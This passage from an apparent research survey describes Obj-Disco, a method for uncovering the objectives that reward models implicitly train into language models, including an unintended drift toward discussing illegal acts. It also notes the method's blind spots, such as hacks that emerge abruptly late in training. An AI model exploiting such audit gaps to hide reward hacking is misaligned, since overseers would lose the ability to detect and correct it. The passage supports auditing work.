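Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to unanticipated hacking because it needs examples of the behaviour it is meant to find. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) avoids this requirement by describing the objectives in plain language without relying on a list of known problems. Its method, Obj-Disco, is closely related to IRL but starts from the reward scores used in training and from model checkpoints saved during training.

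Obj-Disco looks for answers whose rewards the current description explains worst. It shows a language model how answers to the same prompts changed during training, asks for new objectives that might explain the change, and keeps the one that most improves the fit. It repeats these steps to build a list of objectives. The resulting descriptions captured more than 90 per cent of the behaviour of several reward models. In a study of safety training, they revealed a growing willingness to discuss illegal acts, which other methods rarely found. A person reading the list could recognise this as a problem without having seen an example before.

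Obj-Disco needs access that an outside auditor may not have. It also accepts an objective only if the model's performance on it follows a smooth trend during training, such as steady growth or growth that levels off. This requirement excludes many accidental patterns, but it could also exclude a hack that appears suddenly late in training.
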